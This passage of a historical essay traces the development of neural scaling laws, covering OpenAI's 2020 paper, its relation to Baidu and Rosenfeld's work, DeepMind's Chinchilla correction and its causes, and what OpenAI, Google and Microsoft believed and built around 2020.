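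Kaplan and colleagues cited Rosenfeld's paper twice. In the main text, they called it "very recent work" that fits a similar equation. In a footnote to their remark about Baidu, they wrote that Rosenfeld's paper appeared after their own work was complete. The two citations have separate entries in the reference list, labelled as if they were different papers, but both are for the September 2019 study. There is no earlier Rosenfeld paper that OpenAI might have used. Most likely, someone added the same reference twice while editing the draft.

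The work completed by late September must have been the experiments. The text cites the October paper only in the introduction, as an example of recent progress in language modelling, and the experiments did not depend on it. The starting date is less certain, but the training text includes web pages that people linked to as late as October 2018, so the main runs probably took place between the end of 2018 and September 2019.

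Outsiders can't check the footnote, but the form of OpenAI's equation supports it, because a team adapting Rosenfeld's equation would more likely have kept its form. Unlike Rosenfeld's, OpenAI's equation treats N and D differently and has no constant for irreducible error. Kaplan and colleagues mentioned a symmetrical alternative, closer to Rosenfeld's, but rejected it because it needed an extra fitted number and did not make the harm from limited data shrink as 1/D.

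### The disagreement over data

Kaplan and colleagues pointed out one conflict with Baidu. In Baidu's results data had to grow faster than model size, whereas in theirs it could grow more slowly. Here is how much more data each rule implies for a model ten times as large:

| Rule | Purpose | Increase in data |
|---|---|---|
| Hestness and colleagues, word models | Match the dataset to the model size that does best on it | × 28 |
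| Rosenfeld and colleagues, WikiText-103 | Get the lowest error from a fixed compute budget | × 5.7 |
| Kaplan and colleagues, finding 4 | Keep the penalty from limited data constant | × 5.5 |
| Kaplan and colleagues, finding 7 | Get the lowest loss from a fixed compute budget | × 2.3 |

The first figure comes from Baidu's rule that the best N grows as D^0.69. This means D grows as N^(1/0.69), or N^1.45, so multiplying N by 10 multiplies D by about 28. The Rosenfeld figure follows from his team's untested condition for efficient compute.

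Much of the conflict between Baidu's 28 and OpenAI's 5.5 arises because the two teams measured different things. The Baidu researchers looked for the best model size for each dataset, with little to stop a model from memorising it. OpenAI used dropout, which randomly disables part of the network (here 10%) during training, and ended each run when the loss on unseen text stopped falling. Under those conditions, Kaplan and colleagues expected a larger model always to do better, so their equation has no equivalent of the best model size that Baidu measured for each dataset.

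Kaplan and colleagues estimated the amount of data needed to keep the penalty to about 0.02, roughly how much the loss varies between two runs of the same model. They also warned that they had not tuned the dropout, and that better ways of preventing memorisation might change the result.

A laboratory can't work out from either figure how to divide a fixed amount of compute between model size and data. OpenAI answered that question in finding 7, but its joint equation implies a different answer. If we take the equation to describe training in a single pass over the data and minimise the loss with N × D fixed, N grows as C^0.57 and D as C^0.43. Ten times the compute then means a model 3.8 times as large and 2.7 times as much data, instead of the 5.4 and 1.9 in OpenAI's rule. This calculation is only suggestive, because the runs on small datasets repeated the same text many times and so used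 more compute than 6ND if D counts each token once. Still, a sceptical reader in 2020 could have done it and wondered whether following the published rule meant using too little data.

### The 2022 correction

Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind published the correction in March 2022. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, recounts that Hoffmann's team found model size and dataset size should grow roughly equally. One of the team's three methods was to fit an additive equation of Rosenfeld's form. Under that equation, N and D should both grow as the square root of C if their exponents are equal.

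Under Hoffmann's rule, a model trained with ten times the compute should have about 3.2 times the parameters and 3.2 times the data. The difference from OpenAI's 2020 rule grows with the compute budget. For a thousand times the compute, Hoffmann's rule gives 32 times the parameters and 32 times the data, while OpenAI's gives about 155 times the parameters and 6.5 times the data.

DeepMind tested the new rule by training Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. It used the same compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters, but four times as much data. *Did Scaling Laws Collapse?* (2026), an essay on the history of these revisions, reports that Chinchilla consistently outperformed Gopher. This is much stronger evidence than another fitted curve, because the two rules recommended different kinds of model and DeepMind had trained one of each.

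Chinchilla's ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter. GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter model that OpenAI introduced later in 2020, was trained on 300 billion tokens, or fewer than two per parameter. At 20 tokens per parameter, the same compute could have trained a model with about 50 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. The essay says that OpenAI's curve directly shaped GPT-3, but the company did not follow it exactly. For GPT-3's compute, the 2020 rule gives roughly 500 billion parameters, which would have left even less data per parameter.

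The 2022 rule is also an empirical fit. According to lecture slides from Princeton, the power law has no theoretical basis, and Hoffmann and colleagues saw their trend begin to curve at high compute budgets. Equal growth may therefore be an approximation that gets worse at larger scales.

### Where the error came from

Hoffmann and colleagues pointed to several differences between their experiments and OpenAI's. *(Mis)Fitting* lists larger models, measurements taken later in training, a different learning-rate schedule, and numbers of training tokens that varied between runs. Researchers usually lower the learning rate gradually over a run. If someone plans a long run and measures the loss halfway through, the learning rate is still high, so the loss is higher than it would be in a run planned to stop there.

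The learning-rate schedule became a standard explanation for the discrepancy. Teaching slides from the University of Maryland describe the 2020 laws as flawed because every run used the same schedule. *Did Scaling Laws Collapse?* summarises the findings of two teams that examined the discrepancy more closely in 2024. Tomer Porian and colleagues tested the schedule explanation and rejected it because they obtained the Chinchilla rule even with a constant learning rate. OpenAI had also tried various schedules on a three-million-parameter model and concluded that the choice was mostly irrelevant.

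Porian and colleagues instead identified three causes. OpenAI had left the network's output layer out of its compute count, had given small models too long a warm-up, and had not tuned its training settings separately for each model size. The other team, Pearce and Song, emphasised that OpenAI had left the embedding out of its parameter count, which matters most for small models.

OpenAI's published details show how large the counting errors could be. One of its smallest Transformers had two layers of width 128, or about 393,000 parameters without the embedding. The embedding adds 50,257 × 128, or 6.4 million. The output layer, which turns the network's result into a probability for every entry in the vocabulary, takes about 12.9 million operations per token. OpenAI counted only 0.8 million for the rest of the prediction, and its table of operations lists the output layer but leaves it out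 of the total. In a model with the dimensions of the full GPT-2, each omission is only about 5% of the total.

These omissions make the best model size seem to grow too fast with compute. Suppose the true rule is that total parameters grow as the square root of total compute. The full GPT-2 has 228 times as many total parameters as the two-layer model, so it should be trained on 228 times as much data, which takes 228², or about 52,000, times as much compute. But under OpenAI's counting method, parameters rise by a factor of 3,750 and compute by a factor of about 850,000. A power law through those two points has an exponent of 0.60 instead of the true 0.5. Miscounting alone could therefore explain a good part of the gap between 0.5 and 0.73.

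The warm-up pushed the result in the same direction. Researchers begin a run with small adjustments and increase them over the first steps, because large adjustments at the start can make training unstable. OpenAI's warm-up lasted 3,000 steps of about half a million tokens each, or 1.6 billion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, training for any model with fewer than about 80 million parameters would have been complete before the warm-up ended. The long warm-up slowed learning in short runs, so small models appeared to need much more text than they did. With little compute, an even smaller model trained for longer therefore seemed best, which made the line through the best sizes too steep.

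OpenAI also set the learning rate with a rough formula that it expected others to improve. It corrected its compute figures for batch size, but could not make a similar correction for every setting.

Small errors like these can shift the apparent optimum a long way because loss changes little with model size near the optimum. OpenAI estimated that a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needs at most 20% more compute to reach the same loss. A slight disadvantage that affects some models more than others can therefore easily double the apparent best size.

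*Did Scaling Laws Collapse?* reports that OpenAI's experimental method reproduces the Chinchilla rule almost exactly once these errors are corrected. It also argues that any team running the study under 2020 conditions would have got the same biased curve. That seems too strong. Komatsuzaki's three models suggested an exponent near 0.5 in June 2019, and Rosenfeld's measurements on WikiText-103 imply 0.57. Both results come from small experiments and might be partly luck, but they show that an independent researcher could have avoided some of OpenAI's mistakes.

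### Corrections to the correction

Hoffmann's paper also contained a mistake. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu and colleagues re-examined its additive equation and found that the published fit matched the data poorly, disagreed with the paper's other two methods, and had implausibly narrow margins of error. The Chinchilla team acknowledged the mistake. The corrected fit agrees with the other two methods, so the case for about 20 tokens per parameter is now stronger than it was in 2022.

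Even so, companies now often use far more data than that. Meta trained the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, almost 1,900 per parameter. OpenAI's rule and DeepMind's both minimise the cost of training, but a company with many users also pays every time the model answers a question, and a smaller model is cheaper to run. Kaplan and colleagues had noted in an appendix that a model smaller than the compute-optimal one is useful when the cost of running it matters.

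The error became a public controversy in mid-2026. Diogo Almeida, who had worked on optimising language models at OpenAI, called it a bug in a blog post and asked for a corrective note on the original paper. He admitted he had missed it too. An article that spread widely on Chinese social media then claimed that the industry had wasted a trillion dollars' worth of compute. *Did Scaling Laws Collapse?* responds to that article and describes the episode as ordinary calibration of an empirical curve. The evidence better supports this reading, since the 2020 paper had disclosed the parameter count, the warm-up and the missing output layer. But the mistake mattered because laboratories made expensive decisions while the rule was wrong.

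### What remained after the correction

The correction did not change most of the 2020 paper's findings. Loss still falls smoothly as models, data and compute grow, and larger models still learn more from each token. But the correction replaced the numbers in finding 7, which contained the paper's most specific instructions for laboratories.

It also removed the basis for one of OpenAI's more ambitious suggestions. Kaplan and colleagues conjectured that the point where their compute law and data law contradict each other, at a loss of about 1.7 per token, might be the lowest loss Transformers could reach, and perhaps the irreducible error of language itself. If data grows in proportion to N, it grows faster than finding 4 requires, and the data shortage that caused the contradiction disappears.

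For the allocation rule, it is therefore slightly more useful to ask when someone would have found a good rule than when someone else would have matched OpenAI's paper. No good rule existed in January 2020, and DeepMind published one 26 months later. OpenAI's paper may have sped this up by giving DeepMind a specific claim to test, or delayed it by giving other researchers an apparently authoritative answer that discouraged them from looking for a better one.

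### The argument over Baidu's priority

In late 2024, people in AI circles argued again about whether Baidu had discovered scaling laws before OpenAI. Sensi Tech Hub's *Did China’s Baidu discover scaling laws before OpenAI?* connects the debate with a November podcast in which Dario Amodei recalled his time at Baidu. He had worked there on speech recognition with Andrew Ng in late 2014, and noticed that the models improved when the team made them larger, gave them more data and trained them for longer.

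Baidu has a good claim to have found scaling laws before OpenAI. Its researchers published power laws for neural networks in four fields 25 months before OpenAI's paper, and showed that the best model size also grew predictably with the amount of data. By early 2019 they had used these curves to forecast what a far larger language model would need. OpenAI's researchers knew this work, consulted its first author on an earlier project, and called it the closest to their own. Amodei, an author of OpenAI's paper, also recalls first noticing at Baidu that larger models do better. His recollection is weaker evidence than the published papers, because noticing an improvement is much less than measuring its size.

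The case for OpenAI's paper is that Baidu's central result was about data, and laboratories later relied on much more. Baidu had no law for model size, no allocation rule, and no tests on Transformers. Rosenfeld and colleagues made a similar criticism in September 2019, before OpenAI had published anything on the subject. They wrote that Baidu and others had shown that a power law in data exists, but had given no way to predict a particular model's error.

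If credit goes to whoever first found a power law in dataset size, it belongs to Bell Labs, which had one in 1993, rather than to Baidu. It is reasonable to credit Baidu for the breadth and scale of its work as well as the equation, but by that standard OpenAI's much larger experiments also deserve credit.

Baidu was ahead of OpenAI on the data law, but behind on compute and allocation. OpenAI's main rival on the joint equation was Rosenfeld's team, which a comparison of only the two companies leaves out.

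Researchers writing in 2025 and 2026 still divide the credit differently. Some name both Baidu's 2017 study and OpenAI's 2020 paper as the foundation of the field, while others start with OpenAI's. *Did Scaling Laws Collapse?* begins its history in 2020 and mentions neither Baidu nor Rosenfeld, even though DeepMind's correction used the same form of equation that Rosenfeld and colleagues had published in 2019.

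## What people inside the labs believed before 2020

Publication dates show when findings reached print, but people can act on unpublished beliefs. The scaling hypothesis is the informal belief that larger models, more data and more compute are enough for large gains in ability. If people in several laboratories already held it firmly, they would probably have built much larger language models within a few years even without OpenAI's paper. If only a handful of people at OpenAI held it, the timing depended much more on them.

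The evidence is emails and memos from the time, and interviews given after scaling had succeeded. The two often disagree about dates and about how sure people were. Many of the emails became public through a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, left in 2018, and later accused the company of abandoning its mission as a non-profit. A jury sided with OpenAI in May 2026, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). Each side released the documents that helped its case, but the dispute was about OpenAI's legal form, not scaling, so neither had much reason to hide what people thought about scaling. OpenAI did have a reason to stress how much money it needed.

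### Speech recognition at Baidu, 2014

The earliest recollection is from Dario Amodei, who recalls noticing at Baidu that speech recognition improved with scale. He had trained in physics and neuroscience, and he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough* (2023) that he was "just fiddling with some dials".

Amodei did not turn this into a law. "I didn't measure things precisely in those days," he told Lex Fridman in *Transcript for Dario Amodei* (2024). He called his observation beginner's luck. At first he assumed that the pattern was peculiar to speech, and he did not know that other researchers thought differently.

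Amodei partly credits his job at Baidu for what he noticed. The company wanted the best possible speech recogniser and had plenty of data and GPUs, whereas a postdoc has to produce something that looks clever and new. If he is right, people at any company with a product to improve and enough data and chips were likely to notice the same thing. Baidu's 2017 study supports this, because it measured what he had noticed while working there.

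Noticing the pattern was not enough, because Amodei thinks most people concentrated on the problem in front of them. Researchers in robotics, for instance, had too little data to scale anything up, and could easily conclude that scaling didn't work. Amodei says he became convinced that the pattern was general only after he met Ilya Sutskever, shortly before Sutskever co-founded OpenAI in December 2015. Sutskever told him that the models "just want to learn". *Improving AI* (Amodei and Midha, 2023) recounts that Amodei spent a year at Google Brain, Google's deep learning laboratory, before joining OpenAI.

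### Sutskever's emails

Sutskever, who became OpenAI's chief scientist, has the strongest reputation as an early believer in scaling. Amodei told Fridman that Sutskever might have been the first. In a passage of *Empire of AI* (2025) reproduced by the website Screvi, the journalist Karen Hao writes that Sutskever felt compute "was king". According to Hao, he believed that training a model at the scale of the human brain would lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.

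He did not always think so. In a February 2016 email to Musk, which OpenAI (2024) published in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, he wrote that "we can't build AI today because we lack key ideas". He added that computers might also be too slow, but he couldn't tell. He thought large clusters of machines were well worth having, but less important than ideas from top people.

By June 2017 he had changed his mind and attributed 95% of progress to the ability to run big experiments quickly. He said this was because engineers had recently learned to spread a single experiment over hundreds of GPUs. Before that, a company with a large cluster could run more experiments than a university, but not larger ones, so universities could still compete with Google. A month later he wrote that the earliest and simplest ideas about neural networks had been right and had only needed modern hardware.

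This is close to the scaling hypothesis, but Sutskever did not claim in the July email that scaling up existing algorithms would be enough. He still thought that several key ideas were missing, such as how to make a system curious, and he expected researchers to find them once they had enough hardware to run the right experiments in seven to ten days.

Sutskever also made forecasts. He was right that compute mattered, but that belief alone gave little guidance, and he was badly wrong about how soon compute would produce results and in which areas. He wrote that within three years, robotics should be completely solved, AI should prove a long-standing unproven theorem and consistently win programming competitions, and there should be convincing chatbots. None of the first three had happened by July 2020. He also expected deep learning hardware to become ten times faster every year for four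 or five years, which would have meant a thousandfold gain in three. NVIDIA's leading training chip became about 2.5 times faster between 2017 and 2020.

He asked for a modest amount of money. Going from 600 GPUs to 5,000 would cost up to $12 million, plus $5–6 million in running costs over the next year. He thought that AGI could ultimately take less than $10 billion in hardware. In *OpenAI and Elon Musk*, a blog post defending its decision to take money from investors, OpenAI (2024) recalls realising in early 2017 that it would need billions of dollars per year. The July 2017 email does call for spending to grow exponentially, so the recollection has some basis, but it makes the early plans sound larger and more definite than they were.

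These plans also had little to do with language. OpenAI's largest project in 2017 was a system that learned to play the video game Dota 2 by competing against itself. In January 2018, Greg Brockman, another co-founder, told Musk that OpenAI had to build custom AI hardware and a massive data centre, and that its "credible path" was this kind of self-play. In December 2018, two months before OpenAI announced GPT-2, the company's head, Sam Altman, sent Musk an update that listed language after Dota and robot hands. He reported fast progress and hoped for short stories and a good dialogue bot in the coming year. So OpenAI's leaders believed they needed massive compute at least 18 months before they made language models its main use.

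### The "Big Blob of Compute"

Amodei wrote the nearest thing to a formal statement of the belief inside OpenAI, in a memo called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He described it from memory in an interview with Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026). The memo argued that cleverness and new techniques matter very little, and that only a few things matter a lot. He thinks he listed seven:

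1. the amount of raw compute
2. the quantity of data
3. the quality of the data and how broad a range it covers
4. how long the model trains
5. an objective that can keep driving improvement at any scale, such as predicting the next word or winning a game
6. and 7. two technical conditions, to do with normalisation and conditioning, that keep the calculations numerically stable

Three of these (compute, data and training time) correspond to quantities in the 2020 paper. Model size is not on the list as Amodei remembers it, perhaps because he counted it as part of compute. More importantly, the list contains no rates. A reader of the memo would have known to use more compute, but not that ten times as much lowers the loss by about 11%, or how to divide it between a larger model and more data.

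The third item goes beyond the 2020 equations, which include the number of tokens but not their content. Amodei recalls that OpenAI's GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of fiction, and that getting better at fiction didn't help it much with other kinds of text. GPT-2 generalised better because it learned from a broad sample of the web.

The date of the memo is uncertain. Amodei says he has held the hypothesis since 2017 and that GPT-1 "had just come out" when he wrote the memo, but OpenAI released GPT-1 in June 2018. He may mean that he had seen it inside the company, since he told Fridman that he first saw GPT-1's results in 2017. He also says that another well-known essay, from March 2019, came "a couple years later", which fits 2017 better. The date matters a little for working out who influenced whom. In mid-2017, Amodei had only his own informal experience to go on, but by June 2018,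 Baidu's curves had been public for six months and a colleague at OpenAI had written about them in his newsletter.

### How sure was he?

Amodei has given several accounts of when he became convinced.

| Interview | What he said |
|---|---|
| Patel, August 2023 | His view formed gradually from 2014 to 2017, and GPT-1 was what really convinced him |
| Amodei and Midha, September 2023 | "The moment was actually GPT-2 in 2019" |
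| Fridman, November 2024 | He got real conviction somewhere between 2014 and 2017 |
| Patel, early 2026 | He has had the same hypothesis since 2017, but it was "a 50/50 thing" when he first saw the scaling in 2019 |

These accounts can be reconciled. He might have been confident by 2017 that larger models would keep improving, and still have given only even odds in 2019 that this would lead to human-level AI. But the accounts also look like what anyone would say when asked, years later, to date a gradual change of mind. They are good evidence that he took scaling seriously before 2020, but not of how confident he was in it in any given year.

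Amodei, one of the strongest believers in scaling, told Patel in 2023 that he had not been prescient about what to do after GPT-3. In 2020 he thought that models had already learned much of the essence of language, and he wondered whether adding other kinds of training would be more efficient than continuing to make them larger.

These interviews also have a selection bias. Interviewers ask Amodei and Sutskever about their early beliefs because those beliefs turned out well and the two men went on to found companies. They don't seek out people who were equally sure in 2017 that robotics was about to be solved, unless, like Sutskever, those people were right about something else. We therefore can't tell from the interviews alone how often this kind of conviction was right.

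Amodei told Fortune (2023) that a group within OpenAI believed more strongly than most of their colleagues that adding compute would keep making models better almost without end. Many in this group later left with him to found Anthropic.

### The results OpenAI kept to itself

What people did in 2019 is better evidence of their beliefs than what they remember. Hao spent time inside OpenAI that year and wrote about it in *The messy, secretive reality behind OpenAI's bid to save the world* (*MIT Technology Review*, February 2020). She described a team called Foresight, which tested how far existing algorithms would improve with more data and compute. By her account, the leadership saw the results as OpenAI's main competitive advantage. The company hid them for roughly six months and told employees and interns not to reveal them. Then, in January 2020, it posted a paper, evidently the scaling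 laws paper, without the usual publicity.

OpenAI's leaders must have believed in 2019 that its rivals lacked these results and would gain from having them, because companies do not usually guard what they think everyone knows. The timing also fits the paper's footnote about Rosenfeld's study. Six months before the end of January 2020 is late July 2019, about two months before Rosenfeld and colleagues published their joint equation.

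Hao also noted that other researchers had posted similar results a month before OpenAI did. She was probably referring to the revised version of Rosenfeld's paper. If so, OpenAI's secrecy protected the joint equation for only about two months, although nobody else had the allocation rule or had tested models as large as GPT-2. In IBM's *Cracking the ‘Empire of AI’*, an interview about her book, Hao says that OpenAI later became much more closed and that outsiders can no longer see what is in its datasets.

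### Where Baidu's researchers went

Researchers take what they know with them when they change jobs, even if OpenAI keeps a document secret. Amodei had moved from Baidu to Google and then to OpenAI by 2016. A few months after OpenAI's paper came out, at least four of the nine people who wrote Baidu's 2017 study had moved to companies that were training large models. Sharan Narang and Yanqi Zhou went to Google, where they co-wrote the October 2019 paper on its T5 language model. Mostofa Patwary went to NVIDIA and worked on its Megatron language model. Heewoo Jun joined OpenAI.

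Google and NVIDIA therefore had staff who had measured learning curves and knew how to do it again. This makes it hard to argue that companies other than OpenAI would have needed years to learn that such curves existed, though it doesn't show that anyone in charge asked these staff about them.

Losing researchers to OpenAI could also have slowed Google down. Sutskever had worked on machine translation at Google before OpenAI existed, and Amodei had spent a year at Google Brain. They were two of the people who believed most strongly in scaling.

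### Did Google and DeepMind believe it?

The best-known account of what the rival laboratories thought is *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), which the independent writer Gwern Branwen wrote after OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May of that year. Branwen asked why Google Brain and its sister company DeepMind hadn't built something similar when they had the hardware, budgets and people to do it. Branwen concluded that they did not believe in the scaling hypothesis the way Sutskever and Amodei did.

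According to Branwen, Google Brain was too practical and too focused on the short term to pay for such an experiment. DeepMind held a "weak scaling hypothesis". It expected to need a great deal of compute, mainly to find the right algorithms, and planned to reproduce the abilities of a mammal's brain one at a time. OpenAI could not afford to compete on those terms, so it made a start-up's bet on an idea that its larger rivals had dismissed. Branwen thinks rivals could have copied GPT-3 fairly easily but lacked "the courage of their convictions".

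If this is right, the delay without OpenAI could have been long, because money would not have helped a company that didn't want to try scaling. Some evidence from the time supports this view. Sutskever estimated in July 2017 that Google Brain had around 100,000 GPUs, more than 160 times as many as OpenAI. He also noted that Google had recently used about 100 times the normal amount of compute searching for a better image classifier design. A lab that fully accepted the scaling hypothesis would have been more likely to spend that compute training a larger model.

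But Branwen was an outsider, and inferred these beliefs mainly from the companies' publications and researchers' tweets. Branwen also counted it against the rivals that nobody had matched GPT-3 by 26 October 2020, only five months after OpenAI announced it. That is little time to plan, fund and train a model of that size.

Google's publications suggest that at least some of its researchers believed in scaling more than Branwen allowed. In January 2017, Noam Shazeer, Jeff Dean and colleagues published *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, which described language models with up to 137 billion parameters. Such a model uses only a small part of its parameters on each word, so the total overstates how much compute it used, but people who thought size unimportant would probably not have built it. Shazeer also co-wrote the T5 paper with the two researchers from Baidu. That paper has a section on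 how best to use four times as much compute, which is close to the question in finding 7, though the team compared a few options and did not fit a law.

OpenAI and DeepMind also differed less than it seems. In his 2017 emails, Sutskever described compute as the way researchers would find the missing algorithms, which is almost exactly the view that Branwen attributed to DeepMind three years later. OpenAI seems to have moved from the weak version to the strong one between 2017 and 2019, as its language models improved. DeepMind could presumably have made the same move after seeing similar results. Branwen lists Shane Legg, a DeepMind founder, among the few people who had expected deep learning to progress this far.

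Branwen's forecasts were mixed too. In the essay's introduction, Branwen called it unlikely that many organisations would change their research philosophies because of GPT-3, let alone start an arms race. Later in the essay, Branwen asked whether GPT-3 would set off a race to build far larger systems, and in October 2025 added the answer "Roughly, yes." The rivals did lack conviction, but that changed once they had seen a model that worked. Branwen admits to being surprised by GPT-3 as well, having expected it to be smaller and the gains from scale to be tailing off by 100 billion parameters.

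OpenAI's founders expected Google to keep developing AI. In May 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. The email is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, which a forum user compiled from the released documents.

### "The Bitter Lesson"

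The most widely read public statement of the belief before 2020 was "The Bitter Lesson", a short essay that Rich Sutton posted in March 2019. Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), worked at DeepMind and was a professor at the University of Alberta. He argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use growing computing power had beaten methods that build in human knowledge. His examples included chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. The lesson was bitter because researchers kept putting their own insights into their systems, which helped for a while and then held them back.

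Amodei says that the hypothesis in his memo was basically the same as Sutton's. Anyone in the field could read the central idea for free by the spring of 2019, and the T5 paper cited Sutton's essay that October. But the essay offered no forecast. It has no equations, and Sutton did not say how much better a system would become with ten times the compute, or what kind of system to build.

Patel, who interviewed Sutton in 2025, describes him as very unpersuaded by large language models. Patel cautiously paraphrases his objection: a system with the true core of human learning would not need billions of dollars' worth of data and specially built training environments. Sutton and Amodei thus started from much the same principle but disagreed about whether to spend heavily on training models to predict the next word. An executive who accepted "The Bitter Lesson" in 2019 could have reached either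 conclusion.

### What moved Microsoft to spend a billion dollars

Microsoft's dealings with OpenAI are the best-documented case of belief in scaling leading to a budget. The technology news site GeekWire traced them through more than 200 documents from the Musk lawsuit. In June 2017, Musk asked Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, for 10,000 servers with the latest GPUs for the Dota project. Altman followed up in August, promising "the most impressive thing yet in the history of AI". The Microsoft executive Jason Zander replied internally that the cost "frankly makes it a non-starter", and OpenAI took the project to Google.

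OpenAI tried again that winter, asking for another $35–50 million in computing credits. According to PC Gamer, Nadella wrote in January 2018 that OpenAI was clearly pushing AI further than anyone else Microsoft worked with, but that Microsoft was only renting out hardware and learning nothing from it. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, was "highly skeptical of an imminent breakthrough in AGI". Harry Shum, who ran AI research there, had visited OpenAI a year earlier and seen no sign of one.

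Eighteen months later, Microsoft invested $1 billion. Scott had looked into how Microsoft compared with Google at training models, and in June 2019 he wrote to Nadella and Bill Gates that the gap had made him "very, very worried". Confino (2024), in *A 2019 email from Microsoft’s CTO to CEO Satya Nadella*, describes the email as a sign of how much Microsoft's rivals had spooked the company. In a memo asking the board to approve the investment, Scott warned that Google had pulled ahead with its own training infrastructure and that Microsoft was "scrambling to replicate" Google's results, GeekWire reported from the trial in May 2026. He also wanted a customer that would push Microsoft's cloud service hard enough to show what the company needed to build. As far as the documents show, he had not come to share OpenAI's view of AGI.

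This memo is evidence against the idea that Google had no interest in scale. Scott was trying to persuade a board, so he had reason to make the threat sound serious, but he specifically worried that Google had become much better at training large models.

Nadella later described a second motive in a deposition, saying that he and Scott had concluded that OpenAI's work on Transformers and large language models was more promising than other approaches. This may be true, but he said it after ChatGPT had made the investment look brilliant. Scott, however, testified that most people at Microsoft "were very skeptical" of OpenAI's claim that its systems would become far more powerful with more data and computing resources, according to Hürriyet Daily News.

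Microsoft announced the deal in July 2019, six months before OpenAI's scaling laws paper came out, so the published paper can't have persuaded Microsoft to pay for the supercomputer that the companies built together. That machine was finished within another six months, and OpenAI used it to train GPT-3. OpenAI may have shown Microsoft some of its private results during the negotiations, in which case the equations would have mattered before they were published. But the reasons Scott gave his board in writing were competition from Google and the needs of the cloud business, neither of which depends on a scaling law.

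According to Nadella's deposition, Gates also wanted Microsoft to do without OpenAI and "just do our own". Scott had told the board that gaps in experience and talent would make an in-house programme "time-consuming and risky". He was arguing for the investment, so he may have exaggerated, but his is a rare estimate from 2019 of what catching up would involve. It suggests that a shortage of people who knew how to train large models could have held up even a rich company with every reason to build them.

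## What other organisations built and published around 2020

In June 2019 Microsoft's chief technology officer was worried that his company had fallen far behind Google at training large models. Eight months later Microsoft announced a language model with 17 billion parameters, eleven times as many as GPT-2. People can exaggerate their beliefs in emails and interviews, but training a model of that size takes months of work and a lot of money. The models companies trained are therefore better evidence than their statements of what they would have done without OpenAI's paper.

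### Four models that came too early to owe anything to the paper

Three other companies published language models larger than GPT-2 between September 2019 and February 2020. GPT-3 is in the table for comparison.

| Model | Developer | Published | Parameters | Training compute (petaflop/s-days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM | NVIDIA | September 2019 | 8.3 billion | 90 |
| T5 | Google | October 2019 | 11 billion | 380 |
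| Meena | Google | January 2020 | 2.6 billion | 1,200 |
| Turing-NLG | Microsoft | February 2020 | 17 billion | 190 |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 175 billion | 3,600 |

The compute figures are estimates. Those for Megatron-LM, Turing-NLG and GPT-3 come from C = 6ND. T5 processed about a trillion tokens, but each token uses only about half of the parameters, because one half of the model processes the input and the other half generates the output. Google trained Meena for 30 days on 2,048 cores of its own AI chips, and the estimate assumes that the cores ran at a third of their top speed.

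Meena and Turing-NLG came out within three weeks of OpenAI's paper, too soon to be a response to it. Microsoft announced Turing-NLG on 10 February, 18 days after the paper. Training it on 256 GPUs would have taken about 19 days even if each had run at the best speed NVIDIA had reported for a single GPU, and Microsoft had to write new software before training could start.

The companies justified their models without a scaling law. In *Megatron-LM*, Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues (2019) worked out how to split each layer of a Transformer across several GPUs, because larger models no longer fitted in the memory of one. In a March 2020 revision, they wrote that larger language models were "dramatically more useful", and cited T5 and another Google model as evidence. Microsoft said in *Turing-NLG* that it was "following the trend that larger natural language models lead to better results". It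 also had a business reason, since one large model shared among many products should be more efficient than a new model for every task.

Google's T5 paper, *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, 2019), cited Baidu's 2017 study among its evidence that larger models trained on more data often do better. This citation directly links Baidu's curves to a large language model built outside OpenAI.

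Google's work on Meena, a chatbot, gave the company another reason to want a lower loss. In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) asked people to judge whether Meena's replies were sensible and specific. Versions with lower perplexity, and therefore lower loss, scored higher. The best version trained only to predict the next token scored 72%, against 86% for humans, and the team thought lowering the perplexity further might close the gap. Kaplan and colleagues had left open whether a lower loss would make models more useful. Within days of their paper, Google published evidence that it did, at least for conversation.

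Google had also spent about a third of GPT-3's compute on Meena, so it was clearly willing to train a language model on that scale. But Meena was far smaller than OpenAI's paper would have advised. With only 2.6 billion parameters, it must have passed over its 40 billion words of conversation more than a hundred times to use that much compute. For the same compute, OpenAI's allocation rule gives about 230 billion parameters, and the corrected rule of 2022 gives about 30 billion. The memory of Google's chips may have limited the model's size, but in this case at least, Google seems to have lacked finding 7 rather than money or interest.

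### Did growth speed up after January 2020?

Developers were already competing to build larger language models by then. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) traces what it calls a "gold rush" to the success of BERT, a Google model released in October 2018 with about 345 million parameters. Turing-NLG came 16 months later and was about 50 times as large, so the record size had doubled roughly every three months. At that rate, the record would have reached 175 billion parameters around November 2020, about six months after OpenAI reached that size with GPT-3 in May.

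That extrapolation is probably too optimistic, because a small model is much easier to enlarge tenfold than a large one. In the 17 months after GPT-3, the record size for an ordinary Transformer only tripled.

Compute is a better measure of effort than parameters. "AI and Compute", a 2018 OpenAI analysis by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. It also said that in many areas "more compute seems to lead predictably to better performance". So OpenAI published the general idea about 20 months before the scaling laws paper, though without equations for loss.

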